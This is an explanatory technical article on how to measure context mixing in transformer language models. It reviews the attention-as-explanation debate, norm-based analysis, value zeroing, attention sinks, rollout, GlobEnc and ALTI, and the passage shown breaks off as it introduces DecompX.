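# Measuring context mixing in transformers beyond raw attention weights

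## What attention weights show and the dispute over attention as explanation

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and revises those vectors in a series of layers. Each layer includes a mechanism called attention, which adds information from other tokens to each token's vector, so the vector for "bank" differs between a sentence about rivers and one about loans. Context mixing is the process by which information from other tokens enters a token's vector at a given layer.

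Attention assigns each pair of tokens a weight between 0 and 1. Anyone with access to the model can easily read these weights and draw them as a heat map, which many papers have treated as a record of which words the model used. In 2019, several research groups tested that interpretation, and their results started a dispute that has not been fully resolved. Since 2020, researchers have also proposed measures intended to improve on the weights, including vector norms and value zeroing.

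### Inside one layer

BERT-base, a Google model used in much of this research, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and represents each token as a vector of 768 numbers. In each head, three learned matrices convert each token's vector into a query, a key and a value, which are vectors of 64 numbers each. To update token i, the head scores every token j, including i itself, by taking the dot product of i's query with j's key and dividing by the square root of 64, the number of entries in the key. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum. This gives the attention weights for token i, which are all positive and sum to one.

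The head multiplies each token's value vector by its weight and adds up the products. One more matrix, the output projection, maps the sum back to 768 numbers, and the layer adds together what its 12 heads produce. Since the output projection is linear, it makes no difference whether it comes before or after the sum. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, used this to write a head's output for token i as

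y_i = Σ_j α(i,j) · f(x_j), with f(x) = (x W_V + b_V) W_O

where α(i,j) is the attention weight, W_V and b_V produce the value vector, and W_O is the output projection. The transformed vector f(x_j) is everything the head could take from token j, before weighting. The weight is therefore one factor of two. Suppose one token has a weight of 0.6 and a transformed vector of length 0.1, and another has a weight of 0.1 and a transformed vector of length 4. The first contributes a vector of length 0.06 and the second a vector of length 0.4, and a heat map of weights would rank them the wrong way round.

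Attention weights do not reflect the rest of the layer. A residual connection adds the token's incoming vector, unchanged, to the output of attention. Layer normalization recentres and rescales the result, then applies a learned scaling and shift. A feed-forward network, the nonlinear part of the layer, then transforms each token's vector separately, and a second residual connection and normalization follow. This is BERT's order; many later models normalize before attention. Each row of weights sums to one regardless of how large the heads' output is relative to the vector the residual connection adds.

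### Two questions, two standards

People who consult an attention heat map may want to know how much of token j entered the representation of token i, which is context mixing, or how much token j affected the final prediction. These two quantities can differ because later layers may cancel or fail to use information that an earlier layer brought in. A score for each input token that measures either quantity is called an attribution.

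Attributions are also judged by two standards, faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects how the model reached its output, and plausibility is the degree to which it matches what people expect. If a classifier labels a film review negative and the heat map highlights the word "waste", the map is plausible, but a reader cannot tell from the map whether the classifier relied on that word. Much of the dispute was about which standard attention had to meet.

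### The tests of 2019

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explained predictions faithfully, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction. Their main model was a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that processes a text word by word in both directions and produces a vector for each word. A single attention layer took a weighted average of those vectors, and a final layer used the average to make a prediction. They trained the model on seven binary classification tasks (film reviews, tweets, news, hospital discharge summaries), on question answering, and on natural language inference, which is deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

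Jain and Wallace tested the first expectation by comparing attention with two other measures of word importance. The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word, here with the attention weights held fixed. Leave-one-out measures how much the output changes when the word is deleted. They compared rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones. Average agreement between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 on one class of a newsgroup task to 0.47 on one class of a diabetes task, with film-review sentences near 0.4. For attention and leave-one-out, the range was 0.05 to 0.44. Gradients and leave-one-out generally agreed with each other much more than either did with attention. When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with an encoder that processes each word on its own, agreement between attention and gradients rose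 to between 0.48 and 0.84.

To test the second expectation, they shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times and left everything else unchanged. In many texts where one word had a large weight, the typical shuffle barely changed the output. They then searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the original weights while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference between the two sets of weights with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which has a maximum of about 0.69, and came close to that maximum for a large share of texts. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the adversarial ones highlighted "was", but the prediction was the same. The clearest exception was the diabetes task, where a few words almost determine a positive case and changing their weights did change the output.

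Neither gradients nor deletion provides ground truth, as Jain and Wallace acknowledged. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) lists known faults of both: raw gradients can mislead when inputs are shifted by a constant, and deletion treats words as independent and produces texts unlike any in training. Weak agreement with these measures is therefore a reason for caution about attention as explanation, but not a refutation. Still, the measures' flaws probably don't explain all of the disagreement, since attention agreed with them better in the word-by-word encoder.

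Serrano and Smith (2019), working independently, applied a less demanding test in *Is Attention Interpretable?* They asked only whether the weights correctly rank the inputs *to the attention layer*, ignoring any earlier processing of the words. They used erasure, setting some weights to zero, rescaling the others to sum to one, and checking whether the classifier's decision changed. Their models classified reviews and questions into five or ten categories, some with attention over sentences and others over all the words.

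Erasing the highest weight usually had more effect than erasing a random one, which supports treating attention as an explanation. But in the recurrent models with attention over sentences, erasing the top weight flipped the decision and erasing a random weight did not in only 7.6 to 12.2% of test documents, depending on the dataset. In 84 to 90%, neither erasure flipped it, even though these models typically weigh ten sentences or fewer. This is probably partly because several sentences in a document may each be enough to identify its topic.

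Serrano and Smith then removed items one at a time in order of attention until the decision changed, and repeated this in order of gradient. If attention ranked items well by importance, few removals would be needed. For 10 of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals in more than half of the test documents. In all 16, the gradient order did better at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order. In models without an encoder, where attention operated directly on word vectors, attention did about as well as gradients or better. They concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance.

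### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but disputed the evidence from adversarial weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for these weights separately for each text, independently of the parameters that compute attention, so they never presented a model that would produce them. An average film review in the data has 179 tokens, and a two-way classifier reduces them to one number, so it is unsurprising that many weightings give the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected to the inference drawn from the adversarial weights. In their view, attention scores serve as "an explanation; not the explanation", and a second explanation does not make the first one false.

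Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests, all on LSTM classifiers. The simplest replaced learned attention with equal weights for every word. On two news tasks, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) barely fell, from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. They dropped both tasks, because a model that does not need attention provides little evidence about whether attention explains predictions. On the diabetes task, the score fell further, from 0.775 to 0.706.

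Next they retrained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary from that alone. The weights varied little on film-review sentences but a great deal on negative diabetes cases, which makes the adversarial weights for those cases look less remarkable.

The third test trained a simpler classifier, one that processes each word without its neighbours, and imposed a fixed set of weights on it. The fourth trained a whole adversarial model, whose objective was to match the original's predictions while moving its attention as far away as possible. The weights from that adversary also went into the simpler classifier, with these F1 scores:

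| Task | Equal weights | Weights the simple classifier learned | Weights from the LSTM | Weights from the trained adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film-review sentences | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Full film reviews | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

On all four tasks, the simple classifier did better with the LSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself. It did badly with the adversary's weights on three of them. The LSTM's weights therefore pick out words that matter for the task, while the adversary's mostly do not. This is good evidence that attention weights are not arbitrary, but weaker evidence that they are faithful, because a word can be useful to the simple classifier even if the LSTM did not rely on it.

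The trained adversaries supported the case against attention as explanation. On all four tasks, Wiegreffe and Pinter found models whose attention differed from the original's by more than 0.4, out of a maximum of 0.69, while their predictions differed by only 0.014 to 0.036 on average. These results were less extreme than those of the text-by-text search, but they confirmed that alternative attention patterns exist. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention counts as explanation depends on the standard. In their view, attention can still provide a plausible rationale for a prediction, but anyone who wants the one faithful account should hesitate to rely on it.

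### What carries over to transformers

Nearly all of these experiments used recurrent networks with one or two attention layers and a single set of weights per layer, so their figures do not transfer to transformers. An LSTM classifier of this kind has one row of attention weights for the whole text, whereas BERT-base has 144 heads and so 144 rows for every token, with no agreed way of combining them. Serrano and Smith noted that they had not tested multi-head attention or self-attention, both of which transformers use. The finding that some tasks do not need learned attention also does not transfer easily, because attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between tokens.

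The same problem affects transformers. In the 2019 models, attention looked worst as an explanation when an encoder had already mixed the words and best when it had not. A transformer mixes them again in every layer, so from the second layer on, a weight on position j is a weight on a mixture. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu et al., 2019) used gradients to estimate this mixing in BERT. A token's own input accounted for a median of 30.6% of its representation's sensitivity after the first layer, 14.4% after layer 6, and 10.7% after the last layer. In the last two layers, another token was the largest contributor 30% of the time. A learned linear map followed by a nearest-neighbour search still recovered the original token for 93% of the final-layer vectors, so it is defensible to label a late-layer position with its word, as long as nobody assumes that the vector contains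 mainly that word.

Brunner and colleagues also gave the adversarial experiments a mathematical counterpart. They call attention weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely, and for long inputs it does not. The argument starts from the sum above. A change to token i's row of weights, δ_1 to δ_n for n tokens, leaves the head's output alone if

Σ_j δ_j f(x_j) = 0 and Σ_j δ_j = 0

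where the second condition keeps the row's sum at one. The transformed vectors have 768 entries each, but all of them come from value vectors of 64 numbers, so they span at most 64 dimensions. The first condition thus amounts to at most 64 independent equations, and the second adds one. With n unknowns, at least n − 65 independent changes satisfy both. Softmax weights are strictly positive, so a small enough change also keeps every weight above zero. The Wikipedia passages that Kobayashi and colleagues ran through BERT averaged 122 tokens, which gives at least 57 independent changes to a row that leave the head's output exactly as it was. At 512 tokens there are at least 447. How far one can go in these directions depends on the row: if nearly all the weight sits on one token, there may be very little room.

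As a remedy, Brunner and colleagues proposed effective attention. They split each row of attention weights into a part that has no influence on the head's output and a part orthogonal to it, and keep only the second. In their BERT data, effective and raw attention coincided for texts of fewer than 64 tokens, but the correlation between them fell for longer texts. The difference can change conclusions, as in BERT's middle layers, where raw attention peaks sharply on [SEP], a marker that BERT's input format places after each passage. The peak disappears in effective attention, so most of that weight had no effect on the head's output. However, effective weights can be negative and no longer form a probability distribution. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) tries to fix this with a different projection.

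*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects that the proof ignores how the head computes the weights. They come from a softmax over query-key products, so identifiability depends heavily on the dimension of the key vectors. With the keys fixed, a 64-number query can vary the scores in at most 64 directions, while a row of 122 weights that sums to one can vary in 121. Many of the alternative rows may therefore be impossible for any query to produce. Wiegreffe and Pinter made a similar objection to the adversarial weights. The objection has some force if the question is whether the model could have attended differently. It has less force against effective attention, because the same part of a row cancels out regardless of how the weights were produced.

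### Where the dispute stands

In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) analysed a deliberately small classifier with one multi-head attention layer and a linear output. They derived an exact formula for its gradients and an approximate one for its LIME scores. LIME deletes random words and fits a linear model to the resulting predictions. For a word that occurs once, the LIME score is roughly proportional to the output layer applied to the word's attention weight times its value vector, minus the same product for the placeholder that replaces a deleted word.

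The attention weight appears in both formulas, which explains why it correlates with the other measures. But a heat map of attention weights cannot show that a word counts against the predicted class, because the weights are never negative. It also cannot show when a word's weight has no effect on the prediction, which happens if the output layer maps the word's value vector to zero. Lopardo and colleagues favor the methods that probe the model from outside. Their model has no residual connections or feed-forward networks, and they warn that the results may not hold for deeper models.

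The 2022 survey of the debate by Bibal and colleagues was more conciliatory. According to Lopardo and colleagues, it argues that the usefulness of attention as explanation depends heavily on the task, and that BERT's attention does well on syntactic tasks such as part-of-speech tagging.

Experiments on more recent language models have mostly provided evidence against simple readings of the weights. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) added a bonus to the attention scores of function words and punctuation, which they had found to matter for prediction in some models. Attention to those tokens rose by 16 to 24% in the models for which they report figures. Predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or a one-billion-parameter LLaMA model, and they may have worsened in a three-billion-parameter LLaMA model. This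 evidence is suggestive at best, because the LLaMA runs used only two random seeds each, and Dangal and Shakya verified the shift in attention at a distance of 5 tokens but looked for its effects at 40 to 90.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) reports a cleaner negative result from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 2,500 prompts that forbid a particular word. The model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 89.6% of failures, but also in 92.6% of successes, so this pattern does not explain the failures, although it would seem to if one looked only at them. A rise in the forbidden word's probability once the instruction was present did separate the two groups, occurring in 27.2% of failures and 12.8% of successes.

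In the one substantial success, *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) used attention weights to predict how much less likely a model's answer becomes when parts of its input are removed. Averaging attention over all heads gave poor predictions for Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model. The researchers then learned one coefficient per head from 2,000 training examples, with 32 random removals each, and used these coefficients to weight the heads on new texts. The resulting predictions were as good as those of methods that need dozens of removals for every new text. The approach also worked on a Llama model and on a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

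This success is qualified because Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed text by blocking attention to it, and attention is the route that the weights describe. Still, the result indicates that the weights hold information about what a model uses, and that averaging the heads discards much of it. A learned coefficient for each head can correct for differences between heads in whether later layers use the vectors they write, but not for how f(x_j) varies between tokens within the same head.

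## How much each token contributes within one layer: vector norms and value zeroing

An attention weight leaves out the length of the transformed vector f(x_j), so the simplest repair is to multiply the two. Kobayashi and colleagues score token j's contribution to token i as

‖α(i,j) · f(x_j)‖

which is the norm (the ordinary length) of the vector that the head adds to its sum for token j. They call this norm-based analysis. It also offers a way to combine heads: add up token j's weighted vectors across all 12 heads of a layer, then take the length of the total, so that vectors pulling in opposite directions cancel.

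If all the transformed vectors in a head had the same length, norms and weights would rank tokens identically. Kobayashi and colleagues measured these lengths by running BERT-base on 992 pairs of consecutive Wikipedia paragraphs. Within a head, the standard deviation of the lengths averaged 22% of their mean. In the most uneven head, the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

### Separators, common words and translation

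The correction is largest for BERT's [SEP] marker, which gets very high weights in many heads. Clark and colleagues suggested in 2019 that a head attends to [SEP] when it has nothing useful to collect, but weights alone could not confirm this. Kobayashi and colleagues found a rank correlation of -0.69 between the weight on [SEP] and the length of its transformed vector. Heads that attend more to [SEP] tend to produce shorter vectors for it, and the product of weight and length is small. The correlation was -0.34 for [CLS], the marker that opens the input, -0.25 for commas and periods, and -0.06 for all other tokens.

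Word frequency is also more closely related to vector length than to attention weight. When Kobayashi and colleagues ranked words from most to least common, the rank correlated at 0.75 with the length of the transformed vector but only at 0.06 with the attention weight. BERT therefore discounts common words mainly by giving them shorter vectors, which a heat map of weights cannot show. Part of the contrast comes from markers and punctuation, since the correlations were 0.69 and 0.28 without them.

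They also tested norms on a task with human reference answers, using a transformer that translates German into English. Its decoder, which produces the English, attends to the German words, and researchers had tried to read off from the weights which German word corresponds to which English one. Kobayashi and colleagues picked the German word with the highest score for each English word and compared the pairs with human alignments. They tried matching the German word to the English word the decoder was about to produce, and to the one it had just received as input:

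| Alignment error in the best layer (lower is better) | Weights | Norms |
|---|---|---|
| With the word about to be produced | 47.7 | 41.4 |
| With the input word | 29.8 | 25.0 |

Norms helped in both settings, and their score of 25.0 is better than the 28.4 of fast_align but worse than the 21.0 of GIZA++, both dedicated alignment programs. The choice of English word mattered more than the choice of score, since changing the word alone improved the weight-based result from 47.7 to 29.8. The weight-based result varied considerably across the five training runs, with a standard deviation of 3.7. Agreement with human alignments tests plausibility more than faithfulness.

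### Attention sinks

Current language models treat the first token of a text much as BERT treats [SEP]. Many heads give it most of their attention, whichever token it is, a pattern known as an attention sink. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026) report in *Contribution Weights* that the first token's weight averages 0.708 in Llama 3.1 8B. Multiplying each weight by the length of the transformed vector lowers the average to 0.159. In *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) measured value vectors in five LLaMA, Gemma and Mistral models and found that the first token's vector was much shorter than a typical one in the same head, with median ratios between 0.05 and 0.30.

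The usual explanation is that softmax makes the weights in a row sum to one, so a head with no useful information to collect must still put its weight somewhere, and a token with a very short value vector is a harmless place to put it. As *One Token Is Enough* (2026) points out, a head's output can be no longer than the weighted sum of the value vectors' lengths, so a head that attends mostly to short vectors barely changes the representation. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested the explanation in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* by training models with an extra learned key whose value they fixed at zero. The sink moved from the first token to the extra key, and the models performed about as well as before.

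In 2020, Kobayashi and colleagues suggested designing an attention mechanism that can collect almost no information without needing a token to absorb the attention weight. Two later models can do this, according to *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (Fu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-OSS adds a learned term to the softmax denominator that absorbs weight but has no value vector, and Qwen3-Next multiplies each head's output by a learned gate between 0 and 1.

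It is less settled whether the first token's short vector has any effect. It probably does, but the effect seems small. Fu and colleagues set the vector to zero and found a negligible loss of performance. Cunningham and Muça Cirone shrank it towards zero in layers 2 to 30 of Llama, and the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose steadily. Both results can hold if the rise is small. There is also some evidence that the vector has a function. Cunningham and Muça Cirone and Mudarisov and colleagues both found that it has a slightly negative cosine with other tokens' vectors, typically -0.1 to -0.2. Cunningham and Muça Cirone think it cancels the drift that builds up from many small weights on other tokens.

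### Length without direction

A norm cannot register opposition of this kind, because it is never negative. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions both get high scores even though together they add nothing. Cunningham and Muça Cirone propose contribution weights as a remedy. With o_i as the output of attention for token i, they define

c(i,j) = ⟨o_i, α(i,j) f(x_j)⟩ / ‖o_i‖² = α(i,j) · (‖f(x_j)‖ / ‖o_i‖) · cos(o_i, f(x_j))

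where the angle brackets denote a dot product. The score is the fraction of the output's length that token j supplies in the output's own direction. The scores sum to one, and a token that works against the output gets a negative score.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine between a transformed vector and the layer's attention output averages about 0.012, so many vectors are nearly perpendicular to the output or point away from it. Their direction therefore matters as well as their length. The first token's average contribution weight in this model is 0.142, close to the figure from norms. In a one-billion-parameter LLaMA model, it is 0.243, compared with 0.147 from norms, so accounting for direction does not always reduce the attention sink further.

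A perpendicular vector still changes the head's output, but contribution weights measure only how much a token supports that output. Like the original norms, they also leave out everything after attention.

### Adding the residual connection and layer normalization

The rest of the layer can greatly change how much each token contributes. In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) showed how to split the output of BERT's first layer normalization exactly into one vector per input token.

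The residual connection is already a sum, so it poses no difficulty. Layer normalization looks harder because it divides by a standard deviation, which is not linear. For a vector y it computes

LN(y) = ((y − m(y)) / s(y)) ⊙ γ + β

where m(y) and s(y) are the mean and standard deviation of y's entries, γ and β are the learned scaling and shift, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means. So if y is a sum of vectors y_j, and s(y) keeps the value it has for the whole of y, then

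LN(y) = Σ_j g(y_j) + β, with g(y_j) = ((y_j − m(y_j)) / s(y)) ⊙ γ

Each token's part passes through g separately, and the results add up exactly to the original output once β, which isn't attributed to any token, is added.

Kobayashi and colleagues then sort the parts into two groups. The context vector is the sum of the parts from all *other* tokens. The preserved vector is the part that comes from token i itself, through the residual connection and through i's attention to itself. The context-mixing ratio is

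r_i = ‖context‖ / (‖context‖ + ‖preserved‖)

They computed the average ratio for BERT-base and for RoBERTa-base, a model of the same design with a different training procedure, and compared it with versions that leave out parts of the layer:

| What the ratio takes into account | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Norms of the weighted vectors | 85.2% | 84.4% |
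| Norms, with the residual connection | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Norms, with the residual connection and layer normalization | 18.8% | 16.2% |

Attention weights alone suggest that almost all of a token's representation in BERT comes from other tokens. Including the residual connection and layer normalization reduces that share to less than a fifth. Much earlier work either ignored the residual connection or assumed that it contributes exactly as much as attention. The latter assumption would put the share just under 50%.

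Kobayashi and colleagues give two reasons why the output of attention is so small relative to the residual. The map from x to f(x) shrinks vectors on average, to about 0.88 of their length in BERT-base by a rough estimate, and heads put much of their weight on short vectors, such as that of [SEP]. The learned scaling in layer normalization reduces the share of context slightly further. In BERT-tiny, the same map lengthens vectors by a factor of about 1.86, and the mixing ratio is correspondingly higher, at 37%.

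Individual ratios in BERT-base ranged from 1.3 to 61.3%. In the middle and later layers, the ratio was 19 to 30% for [MASK], the placeholder for a hidden word that BERT must guess, compared with 15 to 20% overall. This makes sense because a placeholder has little information of its own to preserve. Low ratios may explain why other researchers could remove many attention heads, or make their weights uniform, with almost no loss of performance.

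Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, object that the ratio treats everything in the residual as the token's own, even though from the second layer on the incoming vector already contains context mixed in by earlier layers. They are right that the ratio doesn't measure the total share of context in the finished representation, which can be far larger than the 18.8% that one layer adds. If each of 12 layers kept 81.2% of what it received and the shares simply multiplied, only about 8% of the original token would remain at the end. This crude calculation shows that a low ratio in each layer is compatible with heavy mixing overall. The ratio is still valid as a description of a single layer.

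Kobayashi and colleagues acknowledge that the decomposition also leaves out the feed-forward network, which is nonlinear and does not split into a sum without further assumptions.

### Value zeroing

Mohebbi and colleagues avoid the need for a decomposition by changing the layer's computation and observing the result. To measure how much token i draws on token j in a given layer, value zeroing proceeds as follows:

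1. Run the layer normally and record its final output for token i.
2. Set token j's value vector to zero in every head. Leave all queries, keys and attention weights as they were.
3. Recompute the rest of the layer for token i, including both residual connections, both normalizations and the feed-forward network.
4. Take the cosine distance between the old and new outputs, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between them.

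Repeating this for every j gives a row of scores for token i, and doing it for every i gives a matrix of the same shape as an attention map. The scores include the effect of the feed-forward network because the comparison uses the layer's final output. Value zeroing requires computing the layer again for each token, whereas norms need little computation beyond a single run.

Value zeroing keeps token j's place and attention weight, and removes only its contribution. Deleting j from the layer's input would also change the attention weights, because queries and keys are computed from that input. The softmax would spread j's weight over the remaining tokens, so the new output would reflect both the loss of j and the larger weights on the other tokens. In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) follow the same logic as value zeroing in Qwen3-8B by setting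 selected weights to zero after the softmax, which leaves the other weights unchanged.

Mohebbi and colleagues allow any distance measure that suits the model's representations. They chose cosine distance because earlier studies had found that it worked well for language models, and in their own faithfulness tests the resulting scores did better than norm-based scores. But the choice of distance has consequences, which are easiest to see in a small example.

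### A worked example

This example uses a layer with one head and vectors of two numbers, and leaves out layer normalization and the feed-forward network. The token being updated has an incoming vector of (0, 2), which the residual connection carries forward. It attends only to a separator and two words, A and B.

| | Separator | Word A | Word B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
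| Transformed vector | (0.2, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 3) |
| Weight times vector | (0.14, 0) | (0.40, 0) | (0, 0.30) |
| Norm | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Contribution weight | 0.198 | 0.566 | 0.236 |
| Value zeroing | 0.0017 | 0.0144 | 0.0005 |

The weighted vectors add up to (0.54, 0.30), which has a length of about 0.62. The residual has a length of 2, so the mixing ratio is 0.62 / 2.62, or about 24%, compared with 100% using attention weights alone.

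All the measures except the raw weights rank A first. They disagree about B, which is second by norm and contribution weight but last by value zeroing. Removing B changes the layer's output from (0.54, 2.30) to (0.54, 2.00), which makes the vector noticeably shorter but barely changes its direction, and cosine distance ignores length. In a layer this simple, the disagreement comes entirely from the choice of distance, since value zeroing with ordinary distance would give exactly 0.14, 0.40 and 0.30, the same as the norms.

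Value-zeroing scores also depend on the residual. If the incoming vector were (2, 0) instead, the output would point mostly along A's direction, and the scores would be about 0.0069 for B and about 0.0002 for A. The weights, transformed vectors and norms would not change.

Which score is better for B depends on where the model applies layer normalization. In BERT, layer normalization rescales the vector and would remove most of the length that B added, so a low score is reasonable. The 2021 decomposition doesn't account for this because it holds s(y) at its original value, even though removing B would change s(y). In models that normalize before each component, the longer vector stays on the residual path and later additions change its direction less, so a score that ignores length omits part of B's effect.

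### A later use: competing grammatical cues

*How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi, 2024) uses value zeroing to compare how BERT and GPT-2 draw on context. The models predicted the final pronoun in Wikipedia biographies that contained two to six cues to the person's gender, such as a name, "actress" or "she". The researchers then measured how much each cue contributed to the representation each model used to predict the pronoun.

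BERT drew mainly on the first cue from the middle layers onward, while GPT-2 drew mainly on the last. The first cue was usually a first name, so the researchers replaced names with "he" or "she" to check whether names were responsible, and the pattern stayed the same. For BERT, norms gave results consistent with value zeroing. Raw attention weights showed no clear pattern in either model.

A cue can enter a representation without affecting the prediction, so Amirzadeh and colleagues ran a second experiment. They replaced a cue's value vector with the corresponding vector from a gender-swapped version of the text, rather than with zeros, and measured how far the probability of the correct pronoun fell. The first cue again mattered most for BERT and the later ones for GPT-2, except in texts with only two cues, where the first mattered more for GPT-2 too. Those two cues were typically a first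 name and a surname, and a surname gives little information about gender.

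## Tracing input tokens through all layers: rollout, GlobEnc, ALTI and DecompX

Vector norms and value zeroing score positions in the previous layer. From the second layer on, each of those positions holds a mixture of words, so a high score for the position of "actress" may come from any word in that mixture. Estimating how much of "actress" itself reaches the last layer requires combining the mixing across all layers.

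### Rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed the simplest way to do this. They treat the model as a network of links between tokens in successive layers, where the strength of a link is the share of one token's new representation that comes from another. Multiplying the strengths along a route gives the share that travels by that route, and adding up all routes gives the total. Matrix multiplication does both at once:

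R = Â_L · Â_(L−1) · … · Â_1, with Â_l = 0.5 A_l + 0.5 I

Here A_l holds the attention weights of layer l, averaged over heads, and I is the identity matrix, which represents the residual connection. Row i of R gives each input token's estimated share of token i's final representation. Suppose token 2 attends to token 3 with weight 0.6 in the first layer, and token 1 attends to token 2 with weight 0.8 in the second. Averaging with I halves both weights, so this route adds 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 to token 3's share of token 1's final representation.

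Rollout's formula gives attention and the residual connection equal weights of one half. This would be reasonable if attention added a vector about as long as the one it is added to, but the context-mixing ratios that Kobayashi and colleagues measured in 2021 suggest that other tokens supply less than a fifth of the output of BERT's attention and first normalization. The error grows with depth, and after 12 layers rollout preserves only 0.5^12, or about 0.02%, of a token along the residual connections alone, compared with a rough estimate of 8% from the measured ratios.

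Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the same links as pipes with limited capacity and computes the largest flow from an input token to a later representation. It is much slower than rollout because its running time grows with the fourth power of the text's length rather than the square.

Multiplying many such matrices can also make the rows of the product similar. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, measured this in transformers that predict a person's age from metabolic data, with one token per variable. The rows of the rollout matrix became more similar with depth. When the rows are nearly identical, rollout ranks the inputs almost the same way for every final position, so it gives little information about how the positions differ. Biccari and colleagues use rollout only to describe how attention spreads, not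 as an attribution.

### Better matrices for the same product

Two methods from 2022 kept rollout's multiplication across layers but replaced the attention weights. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022) introduced GlobEnc, which uses the norms of the vectors that each token contributes to a layer's output. These vectors already include the residual connections, so GlobEnc doesn't need rollout's fixed halves. It also includes both layer normalizations, which matters because in BERT, extreme values in the learned scaling of one partly cancel those in the other. GlobEnc leaves out the feed-forward network's output because the network is nonlinear. That output still affects the result indirectly, because the second normalization uses the standard deviation of a vector that includes it.

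ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions) measures each token's contribution differently. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, had two objections to ordinary Euclidean norms:

- A norm ignores direction. Finished token representations tend to point in similar directions, but the vectors that add up to them are spread much more widely, especially in early layers. A long vector may therefore contribute little to the direction of the sum.
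- A few dimensions in these models have extremely large values. The Euclidean norm squares every entry, so those dimensions can dominate it.

ALTI therefore scores a vector by how close it is to the output, using Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences in each dimension. If y_i is the output of attention, the residual connection and the first normalization for token i, and T_i(x_j) is the part of it that comes from token j, then

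d(i,j) = ‖y_i − T_i(x_j)‖₁

c(i,j) = max(0, ‖y_i‖₁ − d(i,j)) / Σ_k max(0, ‖y_i‖₁ − d(i,k))

A vector gets a score of zero if its distance from the output is greater than the output's distance from zero. Dividing each row by its total makes the row sum to one. Multiplying the matrices of all layers then gives the final attributions, as in rollout.

In the three-token example used earlier for norms and value zeroing, the output is (0.54, 2.30), with a Manhattan length of 2.84:

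| | Token itself | Word A | Word B | Separator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector | (0, 2) | (0.40, 0) | (0, 0.30) | (0.14, 0) |
| Distance to output | 0.84 | 2.44 | 2.54 | 2.70 |
| Output length minus distance | 2.00 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| ALTI share | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

The third row is identical to the vectors' norms because no vector here opposes the output. The methods differ when a vector does. If a vector t has the opposite sign to the output y in every dimension, then |y − t| = |y| + |t| in each dimension, so the distance is ‖y‖₁ + ‖t‖₁. This exceeds ‖y‖₁, so the score is zero however long t is. Suppose a third word, C, adds (−0.2, −1) to the example. The output becomes (0.34, 1.30), which is 43% shorter, but ALTI scores C at zero. A norm-based method would score it at 1.02, the second largest after the token itself.

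Clipping also assigns zero to a vector that points the same way as the output but is more than twice as large in every dimension. This can happen when other tokens' vectors cancel most of it.

ALTI leaves out the feed-forward network, and like GlobEnc it ignores the classifier on top of the model. It can estimate how much of a word reached the final representation, but not whether that word counted for or against a particular class, as Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge.

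### DecompX: vectors instead of shares

GlobEnc and ALTI reduce each vector to a single nonnegative number before moving to the next layer, which discards information that the next layer may depend on. Suppose the word "not" adds the vector v to one token and −v to another, and a third token then attends equally to both through a single head. The two contributions cancel exactly, but multiplying the nonnegative shares still gives "not" a positive contribution to the third token.

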